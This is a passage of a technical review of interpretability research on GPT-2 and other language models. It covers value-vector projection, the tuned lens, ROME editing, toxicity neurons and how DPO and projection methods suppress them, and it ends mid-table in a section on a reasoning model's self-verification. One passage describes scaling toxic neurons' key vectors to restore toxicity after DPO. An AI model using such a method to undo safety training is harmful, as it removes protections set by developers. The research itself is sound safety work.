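The 2020 paper reported that when an MLP layer changes the leading token in the residual stream, the new leader is rarely the layer's own top token. It proposed, as a conjecture, that the layer vetoes the current leader. Measurements from 2022 suggest the opposite. In 2,000 texts, Geva and colleagues took the ten neurons in each layer with the largest contributions (activation size times value vector length) and computed the score m(eₜ·v) that each gave to the leading token.

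In a 24-layer GPT-2, tokens that rose to first place and stayed there received an average score of 1.3 from these ten neurons, with a typical maximum of 8.5 and a minimum of −4.9. Tokens that lost first place received 0.1 on average, with a typical maximum of 4.0 and a minimum of −3.6. So a leading token usually loses first place because the neurons raise other tokens above it. In the last few layers, however, some neurons strongly lower the leading token's score. In most layers, the ten neurons account for only about 5% of the layer's total contribution.

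Geva and colleagues also used the most active neurons to predict when the model could skip its remaining layers. They grouped similar value vectors and used the groups active in a layer to guess whether the leading token would remain first until the end. In the Wikipedia model, this rule gave the right final token 94.1% of the time and saved 20.0% of the computation. Linear probes on the residual stream, which they trained for comparison, did about as well, reaching 94.4% and saving 18.8%.

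### Suppressing toxic text with ten value vectors

If value vectors promote concepts, turning on vectors for polite or harmless words should make a model's text less toxic. To test this, Geva and colleagues spent less than five minutes searching the value vectors' word lists in the 24-layer GPT-2 for words such as "safe", "peace" and "thank". They picked ten vectors, all between layers 14 and 23, and fixed their activations at 3 for every input. They then had the model add 20 tokens to each of 1,225 prompts that tend to produce extremely toxic text, and scored the results with Perspective, an automatic toxicity classifier.

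| Method | Toxic continuations (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 unchanged | 58.5 | 21.7 |
| Ten vectors picked by hand | 30.8 | 25.3 |
| Ten vectors picked with Perspective | 52.7 | 23.8 |
| Self-Debiasing | 37.2 | 23.9 |
| Word filter | 46.9 | – |

Self-Debiasing, an earlier method, lowers the probability of words the model would favour if asked for toxic text. The word filter bans certain words. The hand-picked vectors reduced toxicity the most, by 47%, but made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text.

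For the third row, Geva and colleagues drew ten vectors at random from those whose word lists Perspective rated as clearly harmless. Forcing these vectors to an activation of 3 reduced toxicity by only 10%, so most of the hand-picked vectors' effect depends on which concepts they promote. This is only a partial control, because the hand-picked vectors also raised perplexity more and may have disturbed the model more in general.

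The experiment shows that a vector's word list can predict the effect of forcing its neuron on. The intervention held these ten neurons at a level unrelated to the input, so the experiment doesn't show that GPT-2 relies on them when it writes harmless text by itself.

### Reading other weights in the same way

*Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (Dar, Geva and colleagues, 2022) extended vocabulary projection to the rest of the model's weights. An MLP layer adds value vectors to the residual stream but not key vectors, so projecting key vectors needs a separate argument.

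Write E for the matrix whose columns are the token embeddings, so that xE is the projection of x onto the vocabulary. Suppose E′ is a right inverse of E, meaning that EE′ is the identity matrix. Inserting it changes nothing:

x·k = (xE)(E′k)

The left factor gives the residual stream as scores over tokens, so the right factor gives the key vector as weights on the same tokens. Dar and colleagues used the transpose of E instead of the standard inverse because people read only the top of a list of 50,000 tokens, and with the standard inverse the top entries represent the vector badly. The transpose is also easy to interpret, because it scores each token by how strongly its embedding matches the key vector.

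Researchers found readable lists of tokens for key vectors and for parts of attention heads. Some of these lists linked words by gender or geography, but the researchers chose the heads by hand, so the examples don't show how common such lists are. A neuron's key and value vectors often had little in common. In the 24-layer GPT-2, only about 5% of pairs shared at least 15 of their top 100 tokens. So for most neurons, either the words that activate the neuron differ from the words it promotes, or at least one of the two lists is unreadable.

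Dar and colleagues also fine-tuned the last three layers of a small GPT-2 to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and projected the change in each weight. Changes in the key vectors often gave words such as "amazing", "masterpiece" and "incompetence", but changes in the value vectors did not. Reading only the value vectors would therefore have missed the clearest sign of this training.

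To find vectors on a given topic, Dar and colleagues averaged the embeddings of a few words, such as "cm", "kg" and "inches", and ranked all value vectors by their dot product with the average. The studies that search with a probe rank value vectors the same way, but use the probe's direction instead of the average.

### Early layers and the tuned lens

In 2020, Geva and colleagues said it was naive to assume that all layers use the same coordinates. They suggested that agreement might be near zero in layers 1 to 10 because the lower layers use different coordinates. The value vectors in those layers might still contain information about the next token, in a form that the output embeddings don't reveal.

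*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) showed that the logit lens, which projects the whole residual stream onto the vocabulary, can be unreliable. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, it produced no plausible predictions before layer 21. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, its top token was often the input token in more than half of the layers. It also systematically favoured some words. In most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, its average word probabilities differed from the model's by 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. The corresponding difference between the final outputs of a small model and a much larger one from another family was only 0.0068 bits.

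They gave two reasons. Leaving out normalisation, the final residual stream is

x_final = x_ℓ + F_ℓ(x_ℓ) + … + F_L(x_L)

where x_ℓ is the residual stream going into layer ℓ and each F is what a later layer adds. The logit lens replaces all these later contributions with zero, but their average may be far from zero, and the output embeddings may depend on it. The layers also use different coordinates. Belrose and colleagues found that the pattern of correlations between the numbers in the residual stream changes with depth, with a sharp change at the last layer in many cases.

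The tuned lens corrects for both problems with a learned matrix A_ℓ and a learned vector b_ℓ for each layer:

TunedLens(x_ℓ) = LogitLens(A_ℓ x_ℓ + b_ℓ)

The vector approximates the average of the missing contributions, and the matrix converts the layer's coordinates to those of the output. Belrose and colleagues froze the model and trained both to match its final probabilities as closely as possible. The tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens in all the models they tested, and it was much less biased. A lens trained for one layer performed only modestly worse on nearby layers.

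By linearity, one can read a value vector through the same translation, scoring token t by eₜ·(A_ℓ v) instead of eₜ·v. The scores then depend on training data as well as the model's weights, because the tuned lens is itself a probe. It is less likely than most probes to learn facts that the model doesn't use, because it is trained to match the model's output rather than external labels. But it may still learn a shortcut to something the model computes only in later layers. If the residual stream in layer 5 contains "capital" and "France", for example, the lens could output "Paris" before the model has retrieved it.

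To test the lens, Belrose and colleagues found the directions in the residual stream that most affect its output and removed them from the running model. Removing them tended to have an unusually large effect on the model's output too. This is evidence that the lens relies on much of the same information as the model, though the model may use it only in later layers.

### Two meanings of "key"

In research on editing facts, "key" often means something else. *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER* (Benz, Stöpler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two uses. Geva and colleagues use "key" for the input weights of one neuron, so a layer has as many keys as neurons, and these keys are the same for every input. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the editing method ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), uses "key" for the whole list of a layer's activations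 for one input, so the key can change with the input. The output matrix W, whose columns are the value vectors, maps this list to the layer's output, which Meng and colleagues call the value.

The editing method starts from the observation that any matrix can act as a memory that maps keys to values, as *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) explains. To change a fact, ROME records the layer's activations k\* at the last token of the subject, for instance "Eiffel Tower". It then uses gradient descent to find an output v\* that would make the model give the new answer. Finally it changes the matrix:

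W′ = W + (v\* − Wk\*) (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

Multiplying W′ by k\* gives Wk\* + (v\* − Wk\*), which equals v\*. The matrix C records how activations vary together in ordinary text and keeps the change small for typical inputs.

Each column of W is one neuron's value vector, so the formula adds a multiple of the same vector, v\* − Wk\*, to every value vector in the layer. The multiple is the neuron's entry in C⁻¹k\*, divided by a number that is the same for every neuron. So a ROME edit usually spreads the new fact over the whole layer. Its success would be evidence that an MLP layer can hold a fact, but not that any single neuron does.

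### Knowledge neurons and later tests

Dai and colleagues made the stronger claim about single neurons. As Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, recount, they proposed that two to five "knowledge neurons" hold a fact such as the capital of Canada. To find them, they gave each neuron a score,

αᵢ = mᵢ ∫₀¹ P′(γmᵢ) dγ

where P is the probability of the correct answer as a function of the neuron's activation and P′ is its derivative. The integral works out to P(mᵢ) − P(0), the amount by which the probability would fall if one ablated that neuron alone. It is therefore no surprise that suppressing the selected neurons makes the correct answer less likely. The small number of neurons is partly a product of the method as well. In the version that Niu and colleagues used, the search adjusts its threshold until between two and five neurons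 remain.

Niu and colleagues applied the method to grammar. In BERT, they found one neuron for the singular words "this" and "that" and another for the plural "these" and "those". Suppressing the plural neuron made other plural words, such as "both" and "several", less likely too. It also lowered the probability of "scattered", which is grammatically correct with a singular noun but occurs more often with plurals. The neuron's effect seems to reflect which words occur together, which only partly matches the grammatical rule.

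These changes in probability rarely changed the model's choice. When Niu and colleagues suppressed the neurons, at most 5.2% of BERT's grammatical choices flipped. For facts, they cite earlier tests in which editing knowledge neurons produced the intended answer in 1.66% to 47.86% of cases, depending on the model and dataset.

ROME did much better on that measure, with success rates of 96% to 100% in GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-2, but the edits often failed to carry over to related statements. After an edit that made Rome the capital of Canada, GPT-2 XL completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome" but still completed "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada". After another edit, it recommended a lawyer for a toothache and a dentist for tooth pain. Niu and colleagues conclude that MLP weights store patterns of word use that people can often interpret, and they call the knowledge neuron thesis "at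 best, an oversimplification".

Benz and colleagues followed an edited fact through the layers of GPT-2 XL with the logit lens. In the original model, words related to South Africa, Elon Musk's birthplace, first appeared among the top ten tokens in layer 39. After a ROME edit in layer 17 that changed his birthplace to Germany, "Germany" was already the top token in layer 24, so the model did not process the new fact the same way as the old one. They also repeated the test that Meng and colleagues had used to choose which layer to edit. The test adds noise to the subject's tokens, then restores the original internal vectors one at a time to see which brings back the correct answer. For three phrasings of the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, the test pointed to layers 12, 16 and 20.

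## Toxic value vectors found with a probe, 2024 to 2026

Geva and colleagues picked their ten harmless value vectors by searching word lists by hand. Reading every vector in even a small GPT-2 would take thousands of hours. In January 2024, Lee and colleagues used a linear probe to choose which vectors to read. They trained the probe to recognise toxic text, ranked all the value vectors in GPT-2 medium by how closely they pointed in the probe's direction, and read the top-ranked ones.

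### Ranking value vectors by a probe

The procedure has four steps:

1. Run 561,808 online comments, each labelled toxic or non-toxic, through the model. Average the last layer's residual stream over all tokens of a comment, and fit a linear probe to these averages, holding out a tenth of the comments for testing. This gives a direction w of 1,024 numbers.
2. Compute the cosine similarity between w and each of the 98,304 value vectors, and sort the vectors by it.
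3. Keep the top 128 and project them onto the vocabulary to see which tokens they promote.
4. Stack the 128 vectors as the rows of a matrix and apply singular value decomposition (SVD), which finds the main directions they share. The first is the unit vector u with the largest possible Σ(vᵢ·u)², and each later one is the best choice perpendicular to those before it.

Only the first step requires running the model. The other steps use just the model's weights and the probe vector w, so the same search works for any behaviour that has a probe. Lee, Sun and colleagues later applied it to a reasoning model.

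The probe labelled 94% of the held-out comments correctly, but most comments in the dataset are non-toxic. *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* (Li, Yong and Bach, 2024) used the same dataset and counted 15,294 toxic and 144,277 non-toxic comments in its training set, a much smaller total than Lee and colleagues report. On these figures, a classifier that labelled every comment non-toxic would be right 90% of the time. The probe that Li and colleagues trained on another model was right 94.31% of the time, so it made about 40% fewer errors than that classifier would. Its AUROC on the test set was 0.862.

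The top-ranked value vectors in GPT-2 medium are easy to interpret. The best match, neuron 770 in layer 19, promotes swear words along with "garbage" and "trash". The second promotes words such as "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant", and the third promotes words such as "whining", "idiots" and "smug". Of the other vectors on the list, one promotes "disgrace", "shameful" and "coward", and another promotes sexual terms. The first SVD direction combines swear words and insults, while the second and third are mostly sexual. Lee and colleagues note that the third is heavily gendered, which they attribute to the dataset and the model.

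The probe was trained on toxic text that the model read, although these vectors are supposed to explain toxic text that it writes. Reading and writing overlap to some extent in the last layer, because the residual stream there is used to predict the next token. Averaging it over an insulting comment therefore also averages the model's predictions of the insults in it. But a model can read an insult and predict a polite reply, and the probe's training labels don't distinguish that case from one in which the model is about to swear.

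### How high a cosine to expect by chance

If the value vectors of GPT-2 medium were random, their highest cosine with the probe direction would be about 0.14, as mentioned earlier. For n random vectors in d dimensions, it is roughly

√(2 ln n / d)

For GPT-2 medium, this gives 0.15, which is slightly too high. The 128 random value vectors with the largest cosines would form a shortlist running from 0.14 down to about 0.09. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 458,752 value vectors of 4,096 numbers each, the top 256 cosines would run from about 0.07 to 0.05.

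Lee and colleagues don't report the cosines of their vectors, so we can't tell whether they exceed these values. The 0.14 figure isn't a strict threshold either, because trained value vectors aren't random. If many of them share a component, any direction that contains it will have high cosines with all of them. A better baseline would rank the same vectors by a probe for an unrelated label, such as whether a text is about sport.

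The word lists give some independent support, because the best of 98,304 vectors would be very unlikely to promote one swear word after another by chance. The support gets weaker further down the ranking. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, repeated the procedure on four models and had GPT-4o check the top ten tokens of the 256 best-aligned value vectors in each. In GPT-2 medium, 59 of the 256 had at least one toxic token, compared with 14 in Mistral 7B, 7 in Llama 3.1 8B and 3 in Gemma 2 2B. Most of the vectors selected in the larger models therefore show no sign of toxicity in their top tokens, although the probes labelled 91% to 96% of comments correctly.

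### Subtracting toxic directions

To test whether the vectors matter for the model's output, Lee and colleagues subtracted a multiple of one of them from the residual stream in the last layer:

x′ = x − αv

They gave the model 1,199 prompts that tend to produce extremely toxic text and scored its continuations with Perspective, the automatic classifier that Geva and colleagues had used. They chose α to raise perplexity on ordinary text to about its level after preference training (explained in the next part).

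| Change to GPT-2 medium | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.453 | 21.7 |
| Subtract the probe direction | 0.245 | 23.56 |
| Subtract the value vector of neuron 770 in layer 19 | 0.305 | 23.30 |
| Subtract the first SVD direction | 0.268 | 23.48 |
| Preference training | 0.208 | 23.34 |

Subtracting a single value vector reduced toxicity by a third, and subtracting the probe direction reduced it by almost half. After the subtraction, the model's top continuations of "Holy" were "Cow" and "Grail" instead of a swear word.

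This result is weaker evidence about the neuron than it seems. Ignoring normalisation, subtracting αv at the end of the model lowers the logit of token t by α(eₜ·v) in every context. In effect, the intervention is a soft word filter that lowers the scores of the words on the vector's list, whether or not the neuron was active. The result confirms that the list contains words that make text toxic, but testing whether neuron 770 causes the model to use them would require ablating the neuron in its own layer. The experiment also doesn't compare this intervention with subtracting a random direction, or a value vector for unrelated words, at the same increase in perplexity.

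### What preference training changed

Lee and colleagues wanted to know what happens to toxic value vectors when a developer trains a model to be less toxic. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common training method that needs pairs of continuations for the same prompt, one preferred (y₊) and one not (y₋). It compares the model being trained, π, with a frozen copy of the original, π₀:

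loss = −log sigmoid(β log[π(y₊)/π₀(y₊)] − β log[π(y₋)/π₀(y₋)])

At the start the two models are identical, so both ratios are 1 and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. The loss falls when the ratio for the preferred continuation rises relative to the ratio for the other one. With β = 0.1, the value used here, doubling the probability of y₊ and halving that of y₋ lowers the loss to 0.63.

After training on about 6,000 pairs, toxicity fell from 0.453 to 0.208, but the weights barely changed. Every value vector, including the toxic ones, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its earlier self. The training settings alone could explain this, because about 6,000 pairs in batches of four make 1,500 steps, and with the optimiser used and a learning rate of 0.000001, a weight can move by only about 0.0015 in total. But Yang and colleagues also found cosines of 0.99 with a learning rate ten times higher,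 so the result doesn't depend on such a low rate.

The activations of the most toxic value vectors did drop on the prompts that had produced toxic text before DPO. A neuron has a positive activation only when the residual stream points sufficiently towards its key vector, and Lee and colleagues explain the drop by a shift in the residual stream. They found a consistent difference between the residual streams before and after DPO, and this shift moved many of the residual streams out of the region in which neuron 770 of layer 19 is active.

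The shift came from value vectors in earlier layers, most of which had, surprisingly, changed in the opposite direction. GPT-2 uses GELU, a smooth version of ReLU that returns small negative numbers for negative inputs, so most of its neurons have slightly negative activations at any time. Suppose DPO changes a value vector by δ and the neuron's activation is −0.1. The change then adds −0.1δ to the residual stream, which points in the opposite direction to δ. Each such contribution is tiny, but thousands of them add up to the observed shift. Lee and colleagues conclude that after DPO the model can still write toxic text, but has learned a small offset, spread over many neurons, that avoids triggering this ability. They suspect the changes are so small and widely spread because DPO penalizes departing from the original model.

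They tested this by trying to undo the training. In the DPO model, they took the seven neurons whose value vectors were most similar to the probe and multiplied their key vectors by 10. Toxicity went back up to 0.458, slightly above the original model's 0.453, while perplexity stayed at 23.30.

Multiplying a toxic neuron's key vector by 10 makes the neuron fire about ten times as strongly when it is active. Lee and colleagues describe this as enlarging the region that triggers the neuron, but the scaling doesn't change the sign of the key vector's dot product with the residual stream, so the region stays the same apart from the effect of a constant term that their formula omits. The stronger firing would promote toxic words whatever DPO had done. In *GloSS over Toxicity*, Duan, Yin and colleagues (2025) multiplied the positive activations of toxic value vectors by 10 in GPT-2 medium without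 any DPO, and toxicity also rose rapidly. Lee and colleagues' test shows that the toxic vectors still promote toxic words after training, as their nearly unchanged weights would suggest, but it doesn't show that DPO reduces toxicity by avoiding them.

### The re-test on four models

Yang and colleagues, including Andrew Lee, tested the explanation directly. If DPO works by lowering the activations of toxic neurons, giving those neurons their post-DPO activations should make the original model about as harmless as the trained one. In the original model, they took the 256 neurons best aligned with the probe, twice as many as Lee and colleagues had kept, and set each one's activation to its average in the DPO model over all 1,199 prompts. They changed nothing else. They scored toxicity with Detoxify, a different classifier, so the scores aren't directly comparable with those above.

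| Toxicity | GPT-2 medium | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 2B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.545 | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.507 |
| After DPO | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.245 | 0.191 |
| Probe direction subtracted | 0.310 | 0.335 | 0.260 | 0.350 |
| 256 aligned neurons patched | 0.465 | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.455 |
| Four neuron groups patched | 0.139 | 0.278 | 0.260 | 0.138 |

Patching the 256 neurons that the probe selects reproduced 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2 medium, 16.5% in Mistral, about 3% in Llama and 2.5% in Gemma. Patching only the neurons with toxic tokens in their lists reproduced 20% in GPT-2 medium and under 2% in the other three models. The 256 neurons matter more than most, but they are far too few to account for the whole effect. In GPT-2 medium they make up 0.26% of all neurons, and their share of the effect is about 90 times that.

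To find the rest, Yang and colleagues measured how much each neuron's contribution along the probe direction changed during DPO. With m and v for a neuron's average activation and value vector before training, and m′ and v′ for those afterwards, the reduction is

Δ = (mv − m′v′)·w / |w|

Between 52% and 58% of all neurons, depending on the model, had a positive Δ and so pushed less towards toxicity after training. The others pushed more towards it, and the two effects largely cancelled, leaving a small net reduction in each layer. Yang and colleagues divided the neurons with a positive Δ into four groups by whether the value vector points towards or away from the probe direction and whether the activation was positive or negative before training.

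| Value vector | Activation before DPO | Change in activation | Share in GPT-2 medium (%) | Share in Llama 3.1 8B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards toxicity | Positive | Falls | 6.9 | 25.4 |
| Towards toxicity | Negative | Becomes more negative | 39.1 | 24.4 |
| Away from toxicity | Positive | Rises | 3.2 | 24.6 |
| Away from toxicity | Negative | Rises towards zero | 50.9 | 25.5 |

The account by Lee and colleagues covers only the neurons in the top row. In GPT-2 medium, 87% of neurons have a negative average activation, as do most of the 100 neurons best aligned with the probe. On average, these aligned neurons with negative activations already push away from toxicity, even though their word lists may be full of insults. Some value vectors that point away from the probe direction promote nothing recognisable, but give a list of swear words when their sign is reversed. Their neurons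 therefore promote swearing when their activation is negative.

Patching all four groups reproduced 85% of DPO's effect in Llama and 94% in Gemma, and exceeded it in the other two models. Patching had little effect on perplexity, but the overlap between the model's continuations and real Wikipedia text (the F1 score) fell somewhat, for example from 0.193 to 0.170 in GPT-2 medium. When Yang and colleagues patched the groups one after another, the largest drop in GPT-2 medium came from neurons in the bottom row, after those in the top row. In Llama, the last group they added, which had positive activations and pointed away from toxicity, made the most difference.

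One pattern that Yang and colleagues report follows from how the groups are defined. In these groups, neurons pointing towards toxicity become less active and those pointing away become more active. Since value vectors hardly change, Δ is approximately (m − m′)(v·w)/|w|, which is positive only if the activation falls when v·w is positive or rises when v·w is negative. Any neuron selected for a positive Δ must therefore show the pattern. Across all neurons, the correlation between the shift in activation and the alignment with the probe was at most 0.004, and Yang and colleagues call the shifts largely random. The nearly equal shares in Llama are also what one would expect if the sign of a neuron's alignment and the direction of its activation shift were independent and each equally likely to go either way.

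The patching result doesn't follow from the definition of Δ, because Δ measures movement along the probe direction, while Detoxify scores the text. When Yang and colleagues patched the remaining neurons, those with a negative Δ, toxicity rose above the original level in all four models, to between 0.536 and 0.853. The probe direction therefore predicts the combined effect of tens of thousands of small changes. Selective patching can reduce toxicity more than DPO because it keeps only the changes that reduce toxicity.

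Yang and colleagues then used the probe direction without preference training. They selected the 55% of neurons in each group whose value vectors were most aligned with the probe, now ignoring Δ, and changed their activations by 1%, always so as to reduce toxicity. This reduced toxicity as much as DPO did in Llama and more than DPO did in the other three models, but it lowered F1 somewhat. Changes of 1% can have such a large effect because they all push the same way along w, whereas most of DPO's changes cancel out.

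### From single vectors to subspaces

Toxicity includes swearing, insults and sexual content, so a single direction may be too simple a description of it. Yang and colleagues computed the three main SVD directions of 128 toxic value vectors in GPT-2 medium. They couldn't sort neurons into consistent groups, because 74.7% of the model's value vectors pointed towards at least one of the three directions and away from at least one other. If each sign were random, the expected share would be 75%. For most neurons, whether the value vector counts as "toxic" in a given direction may therefore be little more than chance.

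Removing toxic neurons has also been surprisingly ineffective. In *Projecting Out the Malice*, Duan, Yin and colleagues (2026) set the activations of the 500 most toxic value vectors to zero, but toxicity fell by only 0.08 in GPT-2 medium and 0.04 in Qwen3-0.6B. Lee and colleagues had reduced it by 0.148, as measured by a different classifier, by subtracting one vector in the last layer. The contrast shows that this subtraction is very different from removing a neuron.

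Removal may do so little because the remaining value vectors can still combine to produce toxic directions. A layer of GPT-2 medium has 4,096 value vectors in a space of 1,024 dimensions, so even after losing 500 of them, it can almost certainly produce any direction by combining the rest with activations of either sign. To stop the layer from producing a direction, one has to remove that direction from every value vector.

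This is the idea of ProFS (Projection Filter for Subspaces), which Uppaal, He and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised Variant of DPO*. It starts from pairs of toxic and non-toxic sentences. At each layer, the method subtracts the model's vector for the non-toxic sentence from its vector for the toxic one, which should cancel what the two have in common. It also removes the average vector of the non-toxic sentences, because this mostly represents common words. SVD then gives the main directions u₁ to uₖ in which the pairs differ, and the method removes them from each value vector:

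v′ = v − Σ (v·uⱼ)uⱼ

The new vector is perpendicular to every uⱼ, so it can't contribute to those directions, whether its activation is positive or negative. In GPT-2 medium, two directions were enough. Their top tokens were mostly swear words, while the third and fourth directions, which the method leaves alone, promoted words such as "disclaimer" and "globalization". Editing layers 11 and above lowered toxicity from 48% to 27% and raised perplexity from 29.7 to 32.5. Skipping the step that removes the average vector lowered toxicity to 10%, but perplexity rose to 95 and the model wrote nonsense. Low toxicity scores can be misleading in general, because broken text is rarely toxic.

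ProFS worked almost equally well when Uppaal and colleagues swapped the labels in half of the pairs, while DPO got worse as the share of swapped labels grew. Swapping a pair's labels changes the difference t to −t, but SVD depends on t only through the product ttᵀ, which stays the same. ProFS therefore finds the axis along which the two sentences differ, whichever sentence is labeled toxic, and removes both directions along it. Uppaal and colleagues also show that in a simplified one-layer model, the first DPO step depends on similar differences within the pairs. DPO averages these differences, so it needs more examples to cancel the noise.

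Duan and colleagues found that ProFS often extracts irrelevant directions in the first and last layers, where toxic and non-toxic sentences differ mainly in context words or punctuation. Their method, GloSS (Global Toxic Subspace Suppression), collects candidate directions from all layers and scores each by the share of its top tokens that appear on a list of bad words. It then combines the best candidates into a single subspace and removes that subspace from the value vectors in many layers. They had found that the highest-scoring directions were almost parallel even though they came from different layers. When they added a toxic direction from layer 14 of GPT-2 medium to the average residual stream of layer 1 or 24, that layer's top tokens also became swear words.

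The resulting subspace had 4 of 1,024 dimensions in GPT-2 medium and 45 of 4,096 in Mistral 7B. Removing it lowered GPT-2 medium's toxicity from 0.480 to 0.208, compared with 0.268 for ProFS and 0.363 for DPO. In the 2026 version, toxicity fell from 0.452 to 0.253 in Qwen3-8B and from 0.427 to 0.245 in Llama 3.1 8B. As a control, which the earlier subtraction experiments lacked, Duan and colleagues removed random subspaces with the same number of dimensions, perpendicular to the toxic one. Toxicity barely changed, at 0.462 in Qwen3-8B and 0.413 in Llama, so the effect depends on which directions are removed. Removing the random subspaces also worsened perplexity more than removing the toxic one did.

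The comparison with DPO is less convincing. Uppaal et al. and Duan et al. trained their DPO models on 2,000 pairs, which reduced toxicity in GPT-2 medium by only 24%. DPO reduced it by 54% when Lee et al. used about 6,000 pairs, and by 61% when Yang et al. used up to five passes through 24,576 pairs. GloSS reduced it by 57% with 500 pairs, so it needs less data than DPO, but it doesn't clearly do better than DPO with more training.

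### The same neurons in seventeen languages

Li and colleagues had meanwhile found that DPO on English pairs also reduces toxicity in other languages. They sampled 25 continuations for each toxic prompt in 17 languages from mGPT, a multilingual model with 1.3 billion parameters. DPO cut the chance of at least one toxic continuation from 46.8% to 3.9%. To explain this, they ranked mGPT's 196,608 value vectors by how well they matched an English probe and took the top 100. Unlike Lee and colleagues, they then kept only neurons with a positive average activation on English prompts that lead to toxic text. This left 36 neurons, so nearly two-thirds of the vectors that best matched the probe weren't active on average on those prompts.

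Many of the 36 value vectors promote words for the same concept in several languages, and the neurons are active on toxic prompts in many of the 17 languages. After DPO on English pairs, their activations fell in all 17. Lowering the activations of the 36 neurons by a fixed amount reduced average toxicity across the languages from 0.175 to 0.032. This is compatible with the finding that removing 500 toxic vectors hardly helps, because removal sets the activations to zero, which only stops the neurons from contributing. A large enough negative offset pushes an activation below GELU's minimum of about −0.17, so the layer subtracts the toxic vector, much as Lee and colleagues did at the end of the model.

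Li and colleagues attribute DPO's success across languages to the suppression of these neurons. They show that the activations fall, but not how much of the improvement this explains. Yang and colleagues' results make it doubtful that 36 neurons could explain most of the improvement, although they didn't test mGPT. Li and colleagues also report a finding that doesn't depend on individual neurons: toxicity fell most in languages whose sentences have internal vectors similar to those of their English translations, with a correlation of 0.73 across languages. The improvement was smallest in languages such as Hindi, Korean and Czech.

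The word lists also include words that aren't toxic but are likely to be common in toxic online comments. One of the 36 vectors, which Li and colleagues classify under sexual content, promotes "girls", "women", "femmes" and other ordinary words for women in several languages. Another promotes "Obama", "politician" and "gender" along with "insult" and "accusations". A value vector can rank highly because it matches the topics of the English probe's training data.

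### One probe behind the training pairs

Lee and colleagues also used the probe to make the training data for DPO. They prompted GPT-2 with sentences from Wikipedia and took its normal continuations as the harmless half of each pair. They generated the toxic half with PPLM (Plug and Play Language Models), a method that adjusts a model's internal vectors during generation so that an attached classifier, here their toxicity probe, gives the text a higher score.

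The toxic examples are therefore texts that GPT-2 wrote while PPLM was pushing it towards w, and DPO then trained the model to avoid them. It isn't surprising if the trained model has moved away from w, or if neurons aligned with w have become less active. Human-written pairs might have changed other neurons. This circularity matters more for the claim that the probe identifies the neurons through which preference training works than for the fall in toxicity, because the classifiers that scored the output use only the text and not w. But those classifiers aren't fully independent of the probe. Detoxify was trained on the same collection of comments as the probe, and Jigsaw, the Google unit that develops Perspective, released that collection.

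Later studies by Yang, Li and Uppaal and their colleagues have the same problem because they all used the same pairs. The problem is less severe for models other than GPT-2 because their probes weren't used to generate the toxic text, although they were trained on the same collection of comments.

Yang and colleagues also used ten words, instead of the pairs or the comments, to find a direction that reduces toxicity. They subtracted the average embedding of "hello", "thanks", "friend", "peace" and "welcome" from that of five toxic words, and used the result in place of the probe direction. As before, they changed the activations of 60% of the neurons by 1%. Toxicity fell to 0.238 in GPT-2 medium, 0.258 in Llama, 0.216 in Gemma and 0.162 in Mistral. This was lower than with DPO in Gemma and Mistral, and close to DPO in the other two. With the same settings, the probe direction reduced toxicity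 further, to 0.159, 0.183, 0.200 and 0.098 respectively.

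## How a reasoning model marks its own answers as right or wrong, from 2025

In *The Geometry of Self-Verification*, from April 2025, Lee and colleagues trained a small reasoning model, which writes out its steps before answering, to solve number puzzles. The model learned to mark each of its attempts as right or wrong, and the researchers looked for the value vectors and attention heads that produce these marks. They also used the marks as labels for their probes, whereas the toxicity studies trained probes on comments that people had written and labelled.

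### A model with a fixed format

In the puzzle CountDown, the player uses arithmetic to combine three or four numbers into a target number. Lee and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, which has 36 layers, on this puzzle by reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely. They gave the model one reward for a correct final answer and another for putting its reasoning between the required tags. Neither reward depended on how the model marked its attempts along the way.

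*Unraveling DeepSeekR1-Zero One Step at a Time* (2025), the first post in a blog series on the project, reports that the model reasoned in loose English early in training, with remarks such as "That's too large", but later always used the same format. Given the numbers 20, 14 and 40 and the target 28, it listed failed attempts such as "40 + 14 - 20 = 54 - 20 = 34 (not 28)" until it reached 28 and wrote "(this works)". Reinforcement learning often makes a model's output less varied. This is usually a drawback, but here it helped because the verdict always follows an opening bracket and starts with "this" or "not".

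Lee and colleagues applied the logit lens just before the verdict in 300 examples and averaged the results. After a correct attempt, the top token was "SUCCESS" in layers 28 to 30, "yes" in layers 31 and 32, and "this" from layer 33 on, with a probability of 0.98 in the last layer. After a wrong attempt, the top token in layers 28 to 30 was a Chinese word for "does not conform".

### Choosing value vectors with the probe

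To find out where these words came from, they trained a linear probe at every layer on 327,680 residual streams, each labelled with the verdict that followed. After the first few layers, accuracy on held-out examples was usually above 90%. A linear probe on a residual stream of this size can fit arbitrary labels for only 2,049 examples, and the training set was 160 times larger, so the probes can't have memorised each example.

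They then ranked the value vectors by their cosine with the probe, as in the toxicity study, but separately in each layer. From each layer they kept the 50 vectors closest to the "this" side of the probe, which they call valid, and the 50 closest to the "not" side, which they call invalid. Over 36 layers, this gives 3,600 vectors, or 0.9% of the model's 396,288.

As in the toxicity study, random vectors would also produce a shortlist, here with cosines of about 0.06 to 0.09 in each layer. The paper doesn't report the actual cosines, but the word lists give some support for the shortlist. Most of the vectors with readable lists are in the second half of the model. The table shows some of them, with Chinese tokens translated.

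| Layer, neuron | Side | Top tokens | Top tokens of the reversed vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26, 744 | Invalid | failed, not enough, can't reach | careful, sufficient, equal |
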